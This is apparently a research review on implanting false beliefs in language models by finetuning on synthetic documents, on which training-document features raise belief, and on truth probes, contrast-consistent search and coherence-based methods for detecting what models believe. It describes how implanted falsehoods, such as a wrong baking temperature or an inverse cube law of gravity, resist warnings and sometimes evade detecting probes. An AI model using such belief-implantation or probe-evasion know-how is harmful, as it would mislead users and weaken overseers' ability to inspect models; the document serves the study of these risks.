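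The inverse cube law also conflicts with facts outside physics textbooks, such as the length of a planet's year. For circular orbits, the year is proportional to the planet's distance from the Sun raised to the power 1.5 under the true inverse square law, and to the distance squared under the inverse cube law. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last about 2.3 Earth years instead of 1.9. Astronomers can measure that year without knowing any law of gravity, and people who write about Mars report it for reasons unrelated to the law.

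However, there is little sign that the models resolved such conflicts on their own. Finetuned models usually kept their beliefs even when someone pointed out a contradiction. The gravity model seems instead to have kept both laws, using the implanted one when it solved a problem and the original one when it looked for an error. If so, finetuning weakened the old knowledge without removing it and made the model's beliefs about gravity less coherent.

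The check is also a form of coherence with everything the model has read, because the model can compare the false documents only with other text. A low prior probability reflects how badly a claim fits that text, not whether anyone has tested the claim. A model pretrained mostly on pseudolaw would presumably resist accurate documents about tax law, much as the agents with poor starting estimates did in Trpin and Justin's simulations.

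To separate the two explanations, researchers could choose common misconceptions that a model confidently repeats and use the same pipeline to implant the truth. If only prior plausibility matters, these truths should be as brittle as the inverse cube law. If they hold better than equally implausible falsehoods, something else the model has learned must support them. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones in a smaller model, but used them to study its internal representations.

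Their main tests also concern isolated claims, and they name larger systems of connected beliefs as a gap. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing such a system. It trained models on synthetic documents about the values a developer wants a model to have. After identical further training, the models had different values depending on which documents they had read. But a value can't be true or false in the way a baking temperature can, so this result doesn't show whether a model would come to believe a system of false claims that conflicts with what it already knows.

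## Consistency, named sources and warnings: what makes training documents believed

Slocum and colleagues made models believe false claims by finetuning them on thousands of synthetic documents, none of which was evidence for the claims. To find out which features mattered, they changed one feature of the documents at a time and trained again. Agreement among the documents made a large difference. Which people and institutions the documents cited made no difference, and for most claims, a notice that the document was false made little or no difference. Other experiments show that models can learn which sources to trust, so why they did not do so here needs explaining.

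### Consistency and restatement

Some of the researchers' initial documents contradicted the universe context, many mentioned the claim only vaguely, and some still had placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised the whole set several times, focusing on a different feature each time. Removing contradictions with the universe context and stating its content more directly both raised belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

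This comes close to the experiment that would show whether coherence causes excess belief, because the documents are worthless as evidence in every version and only their features vary. But it has a confound, because a document that contradicts the universe context may assert a different claim. If a quarter of the cake documents gave 425°F, correcting them would raise the share that give 450°F from 75% to 100%, and a model that only counted assertions would become more likely to answer 450°F. Restating the claim more clearly also adds assertions. To isolate coherence, an experimenter would have to fix the number of times the claim is stated and vary only whether the surrounding details, such as the reason for the higher temperature, agreed across documents.

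Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how realistic a sample of the documents looked. On most subjects it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning at the top. It still came to believe many of the claims after training on them. Each finetuned model then rated the documents on its own subject as more realistic than the original model had, and in a few cases, including the Kansas vote, as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

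### Diversity and number

Models used a claim in related tasks more when trained on varied documents than when trained on paraphrases of the universe context. To test the effect of diversity, the researchers kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to write them. More prompts greatly increased the models' use of the claim in related tasks but had little effect on their answers to direct questions.

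Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force a model to integrate the claim into what it already knows. A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that varied documents are more like the tests. An equipment manual and a bakery safety bulletin, for example, each connect the false temperature to a different subject. In a related comparison, documents with a setting and a genre worked better than plain expository text about the claim, even with the same number of tokens.

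Most claims needed no more than 10,000 documents. Additional documents mainly helped with egregious claims and with the test that shows a model the true and false universe contexts side by side. For the more plausible claims, the researchers could also use far fewer documents and repeat them, keeping the length of training the same, without weakening belief. Repeating a document adds no independent support, yet for these claims it did about as much as adding a new one.

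### Named institutions and technical language

In another test, Claude revised the finished corpus to change how credible the documents looked:

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Well-known people and institutions replace the invented ones | None |
| Believable invented people and institutions throughout | None |
| No affiliations or other signs of credibility | None |
| Lay terms replace technical language | Somewhat lower on some tests |

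The models did not believe documents that quoted a famous cookery school more than documents that quoted nobody, although a reader who didn't know the attributions were false would have had reason to. Rewriting the documents in lay language lowered belief most on the side-by-side test, where the universe contexts are themselves very technical. Slocum and colleagues caution that this revision was less precise than changing names and often made the documents sound generic, so they can't tell what lowered the scores.

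### Notices that a document is false

The researchers then put notices at the top of every document. The shortest stated that the document was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the universe context and pointed out which parts were untrue. A third, meant to be impossible to miss, described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". All three reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When the researchers asked models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the notice and recognised that the documents were false.

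This is the clearest sign of excess belief in these experiments. Each document carried a notice that it was fabricated, whereas a model that finds thousands of unlabelled articles about an unfamiliar event has little way of knowing that they are fabricated. Under the witness model, a reader who accepted the notice should not have become more confident in the claim.

General knowledge of synthetic document finetuning also had no effect on how much the model believed the false claims. The researchers first trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post by the AI company Anthropic that explains the technique, and then implanted the claims.

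This is less surprising given the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the words of a document that begins with the notice. A model could do that by learning that documents of this kind give 450°F, while still believing that cakes bake at 350°F, or by learning that cakes bake at 450°F. The objective doesn't favour either. With the fixed marker in the main experiments, the model similarly learned when to bring up the subject but still believed the claim when asked about it.

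Training on role-play chats instead of documents did prevent belief. The system prompt in these chats set out the universe context, described it as false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the trained model did not believe the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. Another possibility is that the prompt already contained the false information, so the model had less need to store it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer notice also summarised the false context. The chat format also mattered. An instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents eliminated belief in egregious claims and weakened belief in others, but it did not work in every case.

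When models read text while answering a question, they can also recognise that a source is bad without ignoring it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt described the source as 0% reliable. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that models may act on information they explicitly distrust.

### A tag that predicts whether a definition is reliable

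The best evidence that training can teach a model whom to trust comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model called Pythia on facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with meaningless aliases. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote definitions that link an alias to a person. Each definition starts with one of two tags, which are random strings and stand for two sources. One might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias.
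2. They trained the model on these definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases, all as separate examples. Under the reliable tag, the answers fit the definition: if xyz is Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" is "Queen". Under the unreliable tag, they don't: a definition may link abc to Socrates while the answers describe someone who lived in the United Kingdom.
3. They trained the model further on definitions of new aliases for other people. Some had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one, but there were no questions or answers to show whether the definitions were right.
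4. They asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model's answers matched the new definitions more often when those definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted over 20 repetitions with different random tags and aliases. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. Because the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned which tag was reliable from the earlier training.

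The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition almost equally well, so it had learned what both sources stated. When answering questions, however, it relied more on the source with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the first round of training changed how the model learned in the next, although the procedure was not designed to do that. The later training contained no questions, so favouring the reliable tag did not even help the model there.

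The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted reliability. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of aliases and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95%, the tags influenced the model more than direct evidence about each alias did. The model adopted false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though its training data included five answers about each alias that showed which definitions were true.

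Some results remain unexplained. When the researchers asked for names, the model did better on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This did not happen when all the training took place in a single stage. The effect also generally required the person's name to come last in the definition. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers reproduced it in other language models, and in an image classifier where a pattern of pixels served as the tag, but always with artificial data.

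### How training could change later learning

One proposed mechanism concerns gradients. The gradient of a loss shows how each weight affects it, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition, g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias, and η the size of the step. Learning the definition changes the loss on the question, L_q, to approximately

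L_q(θ − ηg_d) ≈ L_q(θ) − η(g_d · g_q)

where θ stands for the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to predict the definition without getting any better at the question.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle between these gradients for new definitions, before the model had trained on any of them, and found that the gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. This explains how a model could learn two texts equally well and use only one, but not why the first round of training produces the alignment. Training on small batches is known to favour aligned gradients, and the effect almost vanished when the researchers used the entire dataset as one batch. However, the model then did worse at everything, so the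 test is inconclusive.

A different explanation is that the model stores definitions from the two sources in different places and learns to use only one of them. With the standard word order, however, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations while it answered a question could not tell which tag the alias's definition had carried. The model therefore probably doesn't recall the source when it answers, so any discounting of a source has to happen during training.

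In another variant, which bears on the notices, the researchers skipped the first round of training and used "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model favoured the "is" statements when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. It presumably knew what "not" means from pretraining, yet it did not learn differently from denials than from assertions in every respect.

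### Truthful personas and formal texts

Models might learn something similar from pretraining without any tags, if they group truthful authors into a persona as Joshi and colleagues propose. They would then place the US Centers for Disease Control and the conspiracy website InfoWars, for example, in different groups.

Further tests suggest that the chatbot Alpaca became more truthful after finetuning on truthful answers because the training selected a persona the model already had. Training on a fifth of the available questions worked as well as using the full training set. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia questions or web searches did not make the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. A simple classifier could also use Alpaca's activations while it read a question to predict, better than chance, whether it would answer truthfully.

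The evidence for a general truthful persona is weaker on other material. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful finetuning raised the score from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error, while untruthful finetuning lowered it to 30.7%. Many questions in the main test also contain a false assumption, so a model could do fairly well by learning to answer "no".

Joshi and colleagues trained models on arithmetic by truthful and untruthful authors. They found that the activations contained both the true and the false answer, whichever kind of author the model was imitating. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one to output. If chatbots work similarly, this could explain why training a model to pretend leaves its ordinary answers unchanged. It would also fit the gravity model, which seems to have kept both the true and the false law.

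Li and colleagues found that models preferred newspaper-style texts to novels. The models also preferred scientific reports to novels, in 61.8% of comparisons, and showed no clear preference between scientific reports and newspapers. Larger models preferred newspapers to social media more strongly, and the preference also appeared in two models developed for Chinese.

Li and colleagues tried to undo the preference to test whether it comes from formal texts' agreement with the rest of the corpus. They finetuned a model on conflicting biographies in the two styles and added neutral texts about some of the same people. When the neutral texts agreed with both styles equally often, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine out of ten agreed with the novels, the model preferred the novels, even for people the neutral texts didn't cover. Models could also learn to trust a more abstract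 cue, such as whether a fictitious newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

A model took several passes through the data to learn such preferences, and the position of the source's name seems to matter. The model's activations for sources with similar records became alike when the name came at the start of a text, but not when it came at the end. A language model reads from left to right, so a name at the end can't affect how it processes the words before it.

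### Training with source labels

Pretraining usually presents a text without its source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, added the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the top of each document for the first 90% of training, and left it out for the rest so that the model would also work without it. The model did not have to predict the address. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens across ten tests of knowledge and reasoning.

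Replacing the addresses with random strings worked just as well, provided that documents from one site shared a string. The benefit therefore came from marking which documents belonged together, as with Pythia's random tags, and didn't require prior knowledge of Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may simply organise the corpus better without distinguishing groups by quality. Short descriptions of a document's topic worked about as well as addresses, which favours the second explanation.

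Labels in the prompt also changed the model's answers. On a test of common sense, it got 60.9% right when the prompt began with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan, and 54.7% with no address. The higher score might reflect trust in Fact Monster, but a trivia site also contains many questions with short correct answers, so the address may have led the model to produce that kind of text.

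Stronger evidence that a model can pick out useful documents comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which mixed useful facts with junk text. In one case, the junk made a model store 20 times less useful knowledge. Adding a special token to the start of every useful document reduced the loss to a factor of 2, although nobody told the model what the token meant. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" here refers to how often a subject recurred in the corpus, not whether other texts confirmed the facts.

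Labels that rate quality directly have a mixed record. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that usually takes 100 billion, while quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) then found that quality scores and topic labels can help if they are fine-grained. A coarse label may cover too many kinds of document to help a model predict any of them.

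These studies measure how efficiently models learn, so they don't show whether a model trained with source labels would reject a false claim from a poor source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, suggests that models may be bad at judging sources partly because they seldom see several documents on the same subject together during training. It also suggests that more capable future models trained with source labels could learn to do better.

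### Why some cues work and others do not

A source cue can change what a model learns only if earlier training has made the cue predictive. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model two sources, one that the other examples confirmed and one that those examples contradicted. Li and colleagues did much the same with invented newspapers. In both experiments, the cue stopped mattering when it no longer predicted which claims the rest of the data would support.

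Every synthetic document in Slocum and colleagues' finetuning corpus supports the same universe context, so if they all carry a notice, there are no documents on the subject without one. The unrelated web pages in the mix don't discuss the claim. The model therefore can't learn from the finetuning data that claims under the notice tend not to hold in other documents. This account fits the exception for egregious claims, where the model's existing knowledge contradicts the documents and agrees with the notice.

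The model might already have learned from pretraining that well-known institutions are reliable, so a lack of contrast during finetuning doesn't explain everything. Perhaps it had learned this, but the effect was too small to see. Suppose a claim starts with log-odds of −5, or about 0.7%, and each document adds 0.001 if it quotes a famous institution and 0.0007 if it doesn't. After 5,000 documents, the claim would be at 50% with the quotes and 18% without them, but after 40,000 it would be near 100% either way. The experiment also had no documents stating the true claim, whereas Li and colleagues measured which of two conflicting claims the model favored, a test that can reveal a small preference. Still, lay language did lower belief on the side-by-side test, so an effect of names could have shown up there.

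Combining the two experiments would test the explanation directly. Researchers could first train a model on documents about many subjects, some with a notice and some without, along with other texts that contradict the documents with a notice and confirm the rest. They could then implant a new false claim using documents that all carry the notice. If the model now resisted plausible claims too, the notices probably failed before because the training data lacked this contrast. If it still believed them, the cause would be something more basic about how models learn from text.

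Even a model that learned to use source cues in this way would be judging sources by their agreement with other texts. That is reasonable when the other texts are independent, since a source that independent texts keep confirming is probably reliable. But Li and colleagues' model came to trust a group of newspapers because of supporting texts that the researchers had written, and it could not check where those texts came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead models by providing support that seems consistent. Websites that copy one another could gain a model's trust on any subject that few outsiders write about, and the model would then learn more readily from whatever those sites published next.

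## Truth probes and methods that look for consistent answers

Evidence of what a model believes can come from its activations as well as its writing. Each layer produces activations when the model reads a statement, and these may differ between statements the model treats as true and statements it treats as false. A truth probe is a simple classifier for detecting this difference. Researchers train it on statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to others, such as the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. Other methods use no known answers and search for a consistent way to divide statements into true and false. These methods rely on coherence to find truth, so the philosophical objections to coherentism apply to them quite directly.

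### How a truth probe works

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on Meta's LLaMA-2 models using simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". To choose which activations to use, they gave a model the statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then swapped in activations, one at a time, from the same prompt about Toronto. Some of the swaps that changed the answer most were at the end of the statement, including its full stop, so they trained the probes on activations from there.

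If x is the list of activations, a linear probe computes

p(true) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and θ is a direction in the space of activations. Logistic regression chooses θ and b so that the probabilities fit the known labels as closely as possible. A mass-mean probe just subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose that activations consist of two numbers, that a true statement adds (1, 0) and a false one subtracts it, and that the topic adds or subtracts (2, 2):

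| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| False statement | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) |

The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which is the direction that encodes truth. Logistic regression gives (1, −1), because the first number minus the second is 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. This separates the statements perfectly, but moving an activation along (1, −1) changes the topic as well as the truth value. Classifying by the mass-mean direction alone would get two of the four statements wrong. To classify new statements of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark use σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance matrix of activations among statements with the same truth value. Including Σ⁻¹ moves the boundary between true and false, but θ remains the estimate of the truth direction.

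In the larger models, the probes worked well on subjects they hadn't been trained on. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes were also detecting more than how probable the text was. A model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", so true negated statements tend to be improbable. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of negated statements.

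Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. They added θ to the activations for false statements, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, and asked the model to label each statement as true or false. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect is

(D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

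An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing. An effect of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities and tested on the Spanish ones:

| Probe | Making false statements seem true | Making true statements seem false |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
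| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model uses the direction a probe has found. A causal effect also doesn't establish that the direction represents truth. The mass-mean direction between likely and unlikely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, although it predicted truth poorly on other datasets. It may have had these effects because true statements about Spanish words are nearly always more probable than false ones.

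Marks and Tegmark could not separate "true" from "commonly believed" because all the statements they used were simple and uncontroversial. This is a serious limitation for a subject like pseudolaw, where a false claim may be common in a model's training data.

### What probes find in models with implanted falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues used probes to check whether the false claims they had implanted by prompting, editing and finetuning looked like knowledge inside the model. They trained a logistic regression probe on 200 true and false answers to questions about categorising real things, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company. They then applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims. They counted a question as a success for the implanted claim only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

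The probe classified as true most of the claims that researchers had implanted by finetuning on synthetic documents, except the most egregious ones. Surprisingly, it did much the same when the false claim was only in the system prompt. Prompted models often gave up these claims under pressure, so a reading of "true" does not guarantee that a model will keep asserting a claim. The probe may detect what the model is treating as true in the current conversation. Consistent with this, telling models to scrutinise their beliefs lowered the readings more for prompted models than for finetuned ones.

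The probe classified the false claims as true less often when they appeared in ordinary chat answers instead of multiple-choice questions. But in the chat format it also classified many false claims as true on the original model, which had not been trained on the false documents, so it was probably less reliable in that format.

A false claim could resemble known truths in general and still differ from them in a way this probe does not detect. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained adversarial probes to find any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They finetuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents about 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. That made 60 domains, each with true and false statements. They trained a probe on 59 domains and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each domain.

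The adversarial probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. For those claims, the researchers found no linear pattern from the other domains that also separated the falsehood from genuine knowledge. One would expect this if the model had little or no earlier information that conflicted with the false claim.

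Slocum and colleagues included the 20 implanted truths so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising material from recent synthetic documents. When they left these truths out, the probe detected more of the false claims about earlier events but still missed all those about later events. Finetuning therefore leaves a trace of where a claim came from, separate from whether the claim is true.

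### Why a detectable difference does not prove disbelief

A person can believe a fact while remembering that they read it last week in a sensational magazine. Similarly, a model's activations may encode that a claim is recent, surprising or typical of a certain kind of document while the model treats the claim as true. The implanted truths control for some of these differences, but not for features that only the false claims tend to have.

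To see which features an adversarial probe was using, Slocum and colleagues analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many components that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. Some components were obviously connected with falsehood. The probe scored a statement as less true if its activations resembled those for conspiracy theories or false geography. But the score also fell if they resembled those for hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, and rose if they resembled those for normal or cautious things. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have learned to detect claims that documents present as astonishing.

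A causal test like that of Marks and Tegmark would help here. If researchers moved the activations for an implanted claim along the adversarial direction and the model then rejected the claim, the direction would be connected to belief in some way. If only the tone of the answer changed, the probe would probably have found a trace of the documents. The adversarial results also don't prove that the undetected claims are indistinguishable from knowledge, since a linear probe can't detect differences that appear only in nonlinear combinations of activations.

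### Whether related beliefs move too

Probes can also measure how far a false belief spreads. Experiments on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters used a mass-mean probe, trained on the Spanish statements, to compare readings before and after finetuning on synthetic documents. Each model learned one of three stories: the false baking advice, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, or a world where the results of arithmetic depend on location. For each story there were 20 related claims that it made more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated controls. One claim related to the dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. One control was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The baking story had these effects:

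| | 3B model, before | Change | 8B model, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted claim | 0.27 | +0.53 | 0.09 | +0.38 |
| Related claims | 0.48 | +0.27 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Negations of related claims | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

In the smaller model, readings for related claims rose after all three stories, but the controls moved too, so part of the rise may be unrelated to the stories' content. The controls were steadier in the larger model, but readings for related claims clearly rose only after the arithmetic story, by 0.16. The readings for the other two stories suggest that a model can represent an implanted claim as true without doing the same for its consequences. This differs from what Slocum and colleagues found when they asked a 70-billion-parameter model to use implanted claims in related tasks. The difference could come from model size or from the tests, since a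 model may work out a consequence when a task requires it without already representing it as true.

Finetuning on the false stories also narrowed the gap between the average readings for plain truths and plain falsehoods, such as the claim that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the 8B model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. It stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 after training on two sets of ordinary dialogues, but fell to 0.75 after training on mathematics with no false story in it, so a change of subject matter may account for much of the narrowing.

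### Searching for truth by consistency

All these probes need labels, and on a disputed subject the people who supply the labels may be wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that uses none. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has three steps:

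1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the last word alone does not separate them.
3. Train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, by minimising a loss over all the questions.

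For one question, the loss is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is low when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards it for giving one of the texts a low probability. For the question about cats, a few possible answers give these losses:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
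|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's final answer is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no). This average is 0.85 in the top row and 0.15 in the bottom row, so the bottom row's answer is that cats are not mammals. Both rows have the same loss, so CCS can find a direction that separates true from false without establishing which end is true. Burns and colleagues scored each test set with both labelings and kept the higher accuracy. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true end, because "A and B" is true only if both parts are, and a probe with the labels reversed would break this rule.

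Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the model, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations stayed above 80%. UnifiedQA's activations evidently contained information about the right answers that its output did not reflect.

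### Many features are consistent

Burns and colleagues expected that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) shows that this is wrong, because arbitrary features of a question can satisfy the same condition. Suppose that three probes assign these probabilities to "yes" and "no":

| What the probe tracks | Are cats mammals? | Are cats reptiles? | Does tax law bind people who reject it? |
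|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Whether the question is about animals | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| What a pseudolegal author would assert | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Every pair adds up to 1 and every answer is confident, so all three probes have a loss of zero. This is an arithmetic example of the alternative systems objection. Adding conjunctions would rule out the probe for animals, but not the one for the pseudolegal author, who can also use "and" correctly.

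A linear probe can only find features that the activations encode linearly, which rules out many arbitrary features. A more realistic risk is that the probe finds an author's opinions instead of the truth. A model trained on a lot of pseudolaw learns to predict what pseudolaw writers will assert, so it may well represent whether a statement agrees with them. The small models that Joshi and colleagues trained on arithmetic encoded both the true and the false answers, whichever author they were imitating.

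The consistent feature that CCS returns therefore depends on which is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a pair, the wording of the answer, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. The consistency loss may contribute little, since Burns and colleagues could often find a truth direction without it, by taking the main axis along which the adjusted activations varied. If so, CCS succeeds mainly because truth is prominent when models answer ordinary questions, and it gives no assurance of finding the truth on subjects where a popular falsehood is more prominent.

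### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to a model's answers. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a set of unlabelled examples and looks for labels that support one another. It then finetunes the model on those labels. The score for a set of labels is

α × Σᵢ log P(labelᵢ | exampleᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

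The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the pretrained model can predict each label given the rest, and α sets its weight relative to contradictions.

Take four claims: 7 × 8 = 56, 7 × 8 = 54, 9 × 6 = 54 and 9 × 6 = 56. With α = 1, logarithms to base 2 and invented but plausible probabilities, some possible sets of labels would score as follows:

| Labels | Probability of each label given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
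|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.90 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| All "true" | 0.97 | −0.2 | 2 | −2.2 |
| All reversed | 0.70 | −2.1 | 0 | −2.1 |
| One product correct, the other reversed | 0.50 | −4.0 | 0 | −4.0 |

Labelling every claim "true" makes the labels very predictable, so that labelling would score highest if contradictions were not penalised. The reversed labels contain no contradictions. They score lower than the correct labels only because the model has learned from its training text that 7 × 8 is 56, so it is less likely to predict "false" for that claim.

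Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. The version of ICM for large datasets starts with the pretrained model's own labels and repairs any contradictions. It divides the examples into groups, trains the model on all but one group, and has the model relabel the group left out. After doing this for each group and repairing new contradictions, it trains the model on the updated labels and repeats the process. Like Betz and Richardson's self-training, this adds no new information about the subject.

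Yet such methods can work surprisingly well. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that ICM and several related methods have matched finetuning on correct labels. The paper explains this with the link between probability and compression. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, so the most coherent set of labels is also the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model. Choosing that set guards against arbitrary labels, just as preferring simple theories guards against arbitrary ones. The paper calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised, because the procedure is unsupervised only if one leaves out pretraining.

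This explains why ICM works, but it doesn't support the idea that coherence is enough. The labels are good because the pretrained model learned from people who multiplied numbers correctly, and mutual predictability brings that knowledge out. The theory's guarantee also depends on the pretrained model being the best available approximation to whatever produced the data. Pretraining teaches a model to approximate well what people write, which may not be true.

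ICM should therefore fail when the training text doesn't favor true answers over false ones. In Krestnikov's corpora, the correct rule for expanding brackets and the consistent false rule were equally common, so labels following either rule should score about the same. If most of the text on a subject follows a false system, the false labels should score higher. Researchers could test this by running ICM on a model that has learned from synthetic documents that cakes should be baked at 450°F. If ICM only brings out what a model already believes, it should label 450°F as correct, and training the model on that label should strengthen the error.

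### Whether a model's own incoherence signals error

Even if coherence can't identify the truth, a lack of it can reveal mistakes. The best test of this in current models is *Latent Coherence*, which checked seven models against the law of total probability. In one item, three invented news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model reads how accurate each has been in the past. One of them, the Gazette, might be careful or careless. The correct probabilities are

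- the Gazette is careful: 0.258
- the plant will close, if the Gazette is careful: 0.114
- the plant will close, if the Gazette is careless: 0.374

so the overall probability that it will close is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The study collected each probability in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. It then measured the gap in log-odds between the model's direct answer and the probability implied by its other answers. If a model's other answers implied 0.307 but its direct answer was 0.40, the gap would be 0.41.

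GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap, at 0.08, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, at 0.37. Some gaps came only from the wording of the question. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged 0.26, but when the study asked the same questions in three different ways, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero while many of Gemini's persisted. Averaging over several wordings would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini. Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent.

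In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). When the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was 0.1 or less. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be wrong. But a small gap doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since both may be wrong by the same amount.

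A gap between a model's direct answer and the figure implied by its other answers doesn't show which one to correct. When Gemini's answers conflicted badly, the implied figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but when Haiku's did, it was closer only 28% of the time. Over all the items, replacing the direct answer with the implied one would have moved every model further from the truth more often than closer to it. A developer who forced the answers to agree might therefore leave the error in place and lose the gap that pointed to it.

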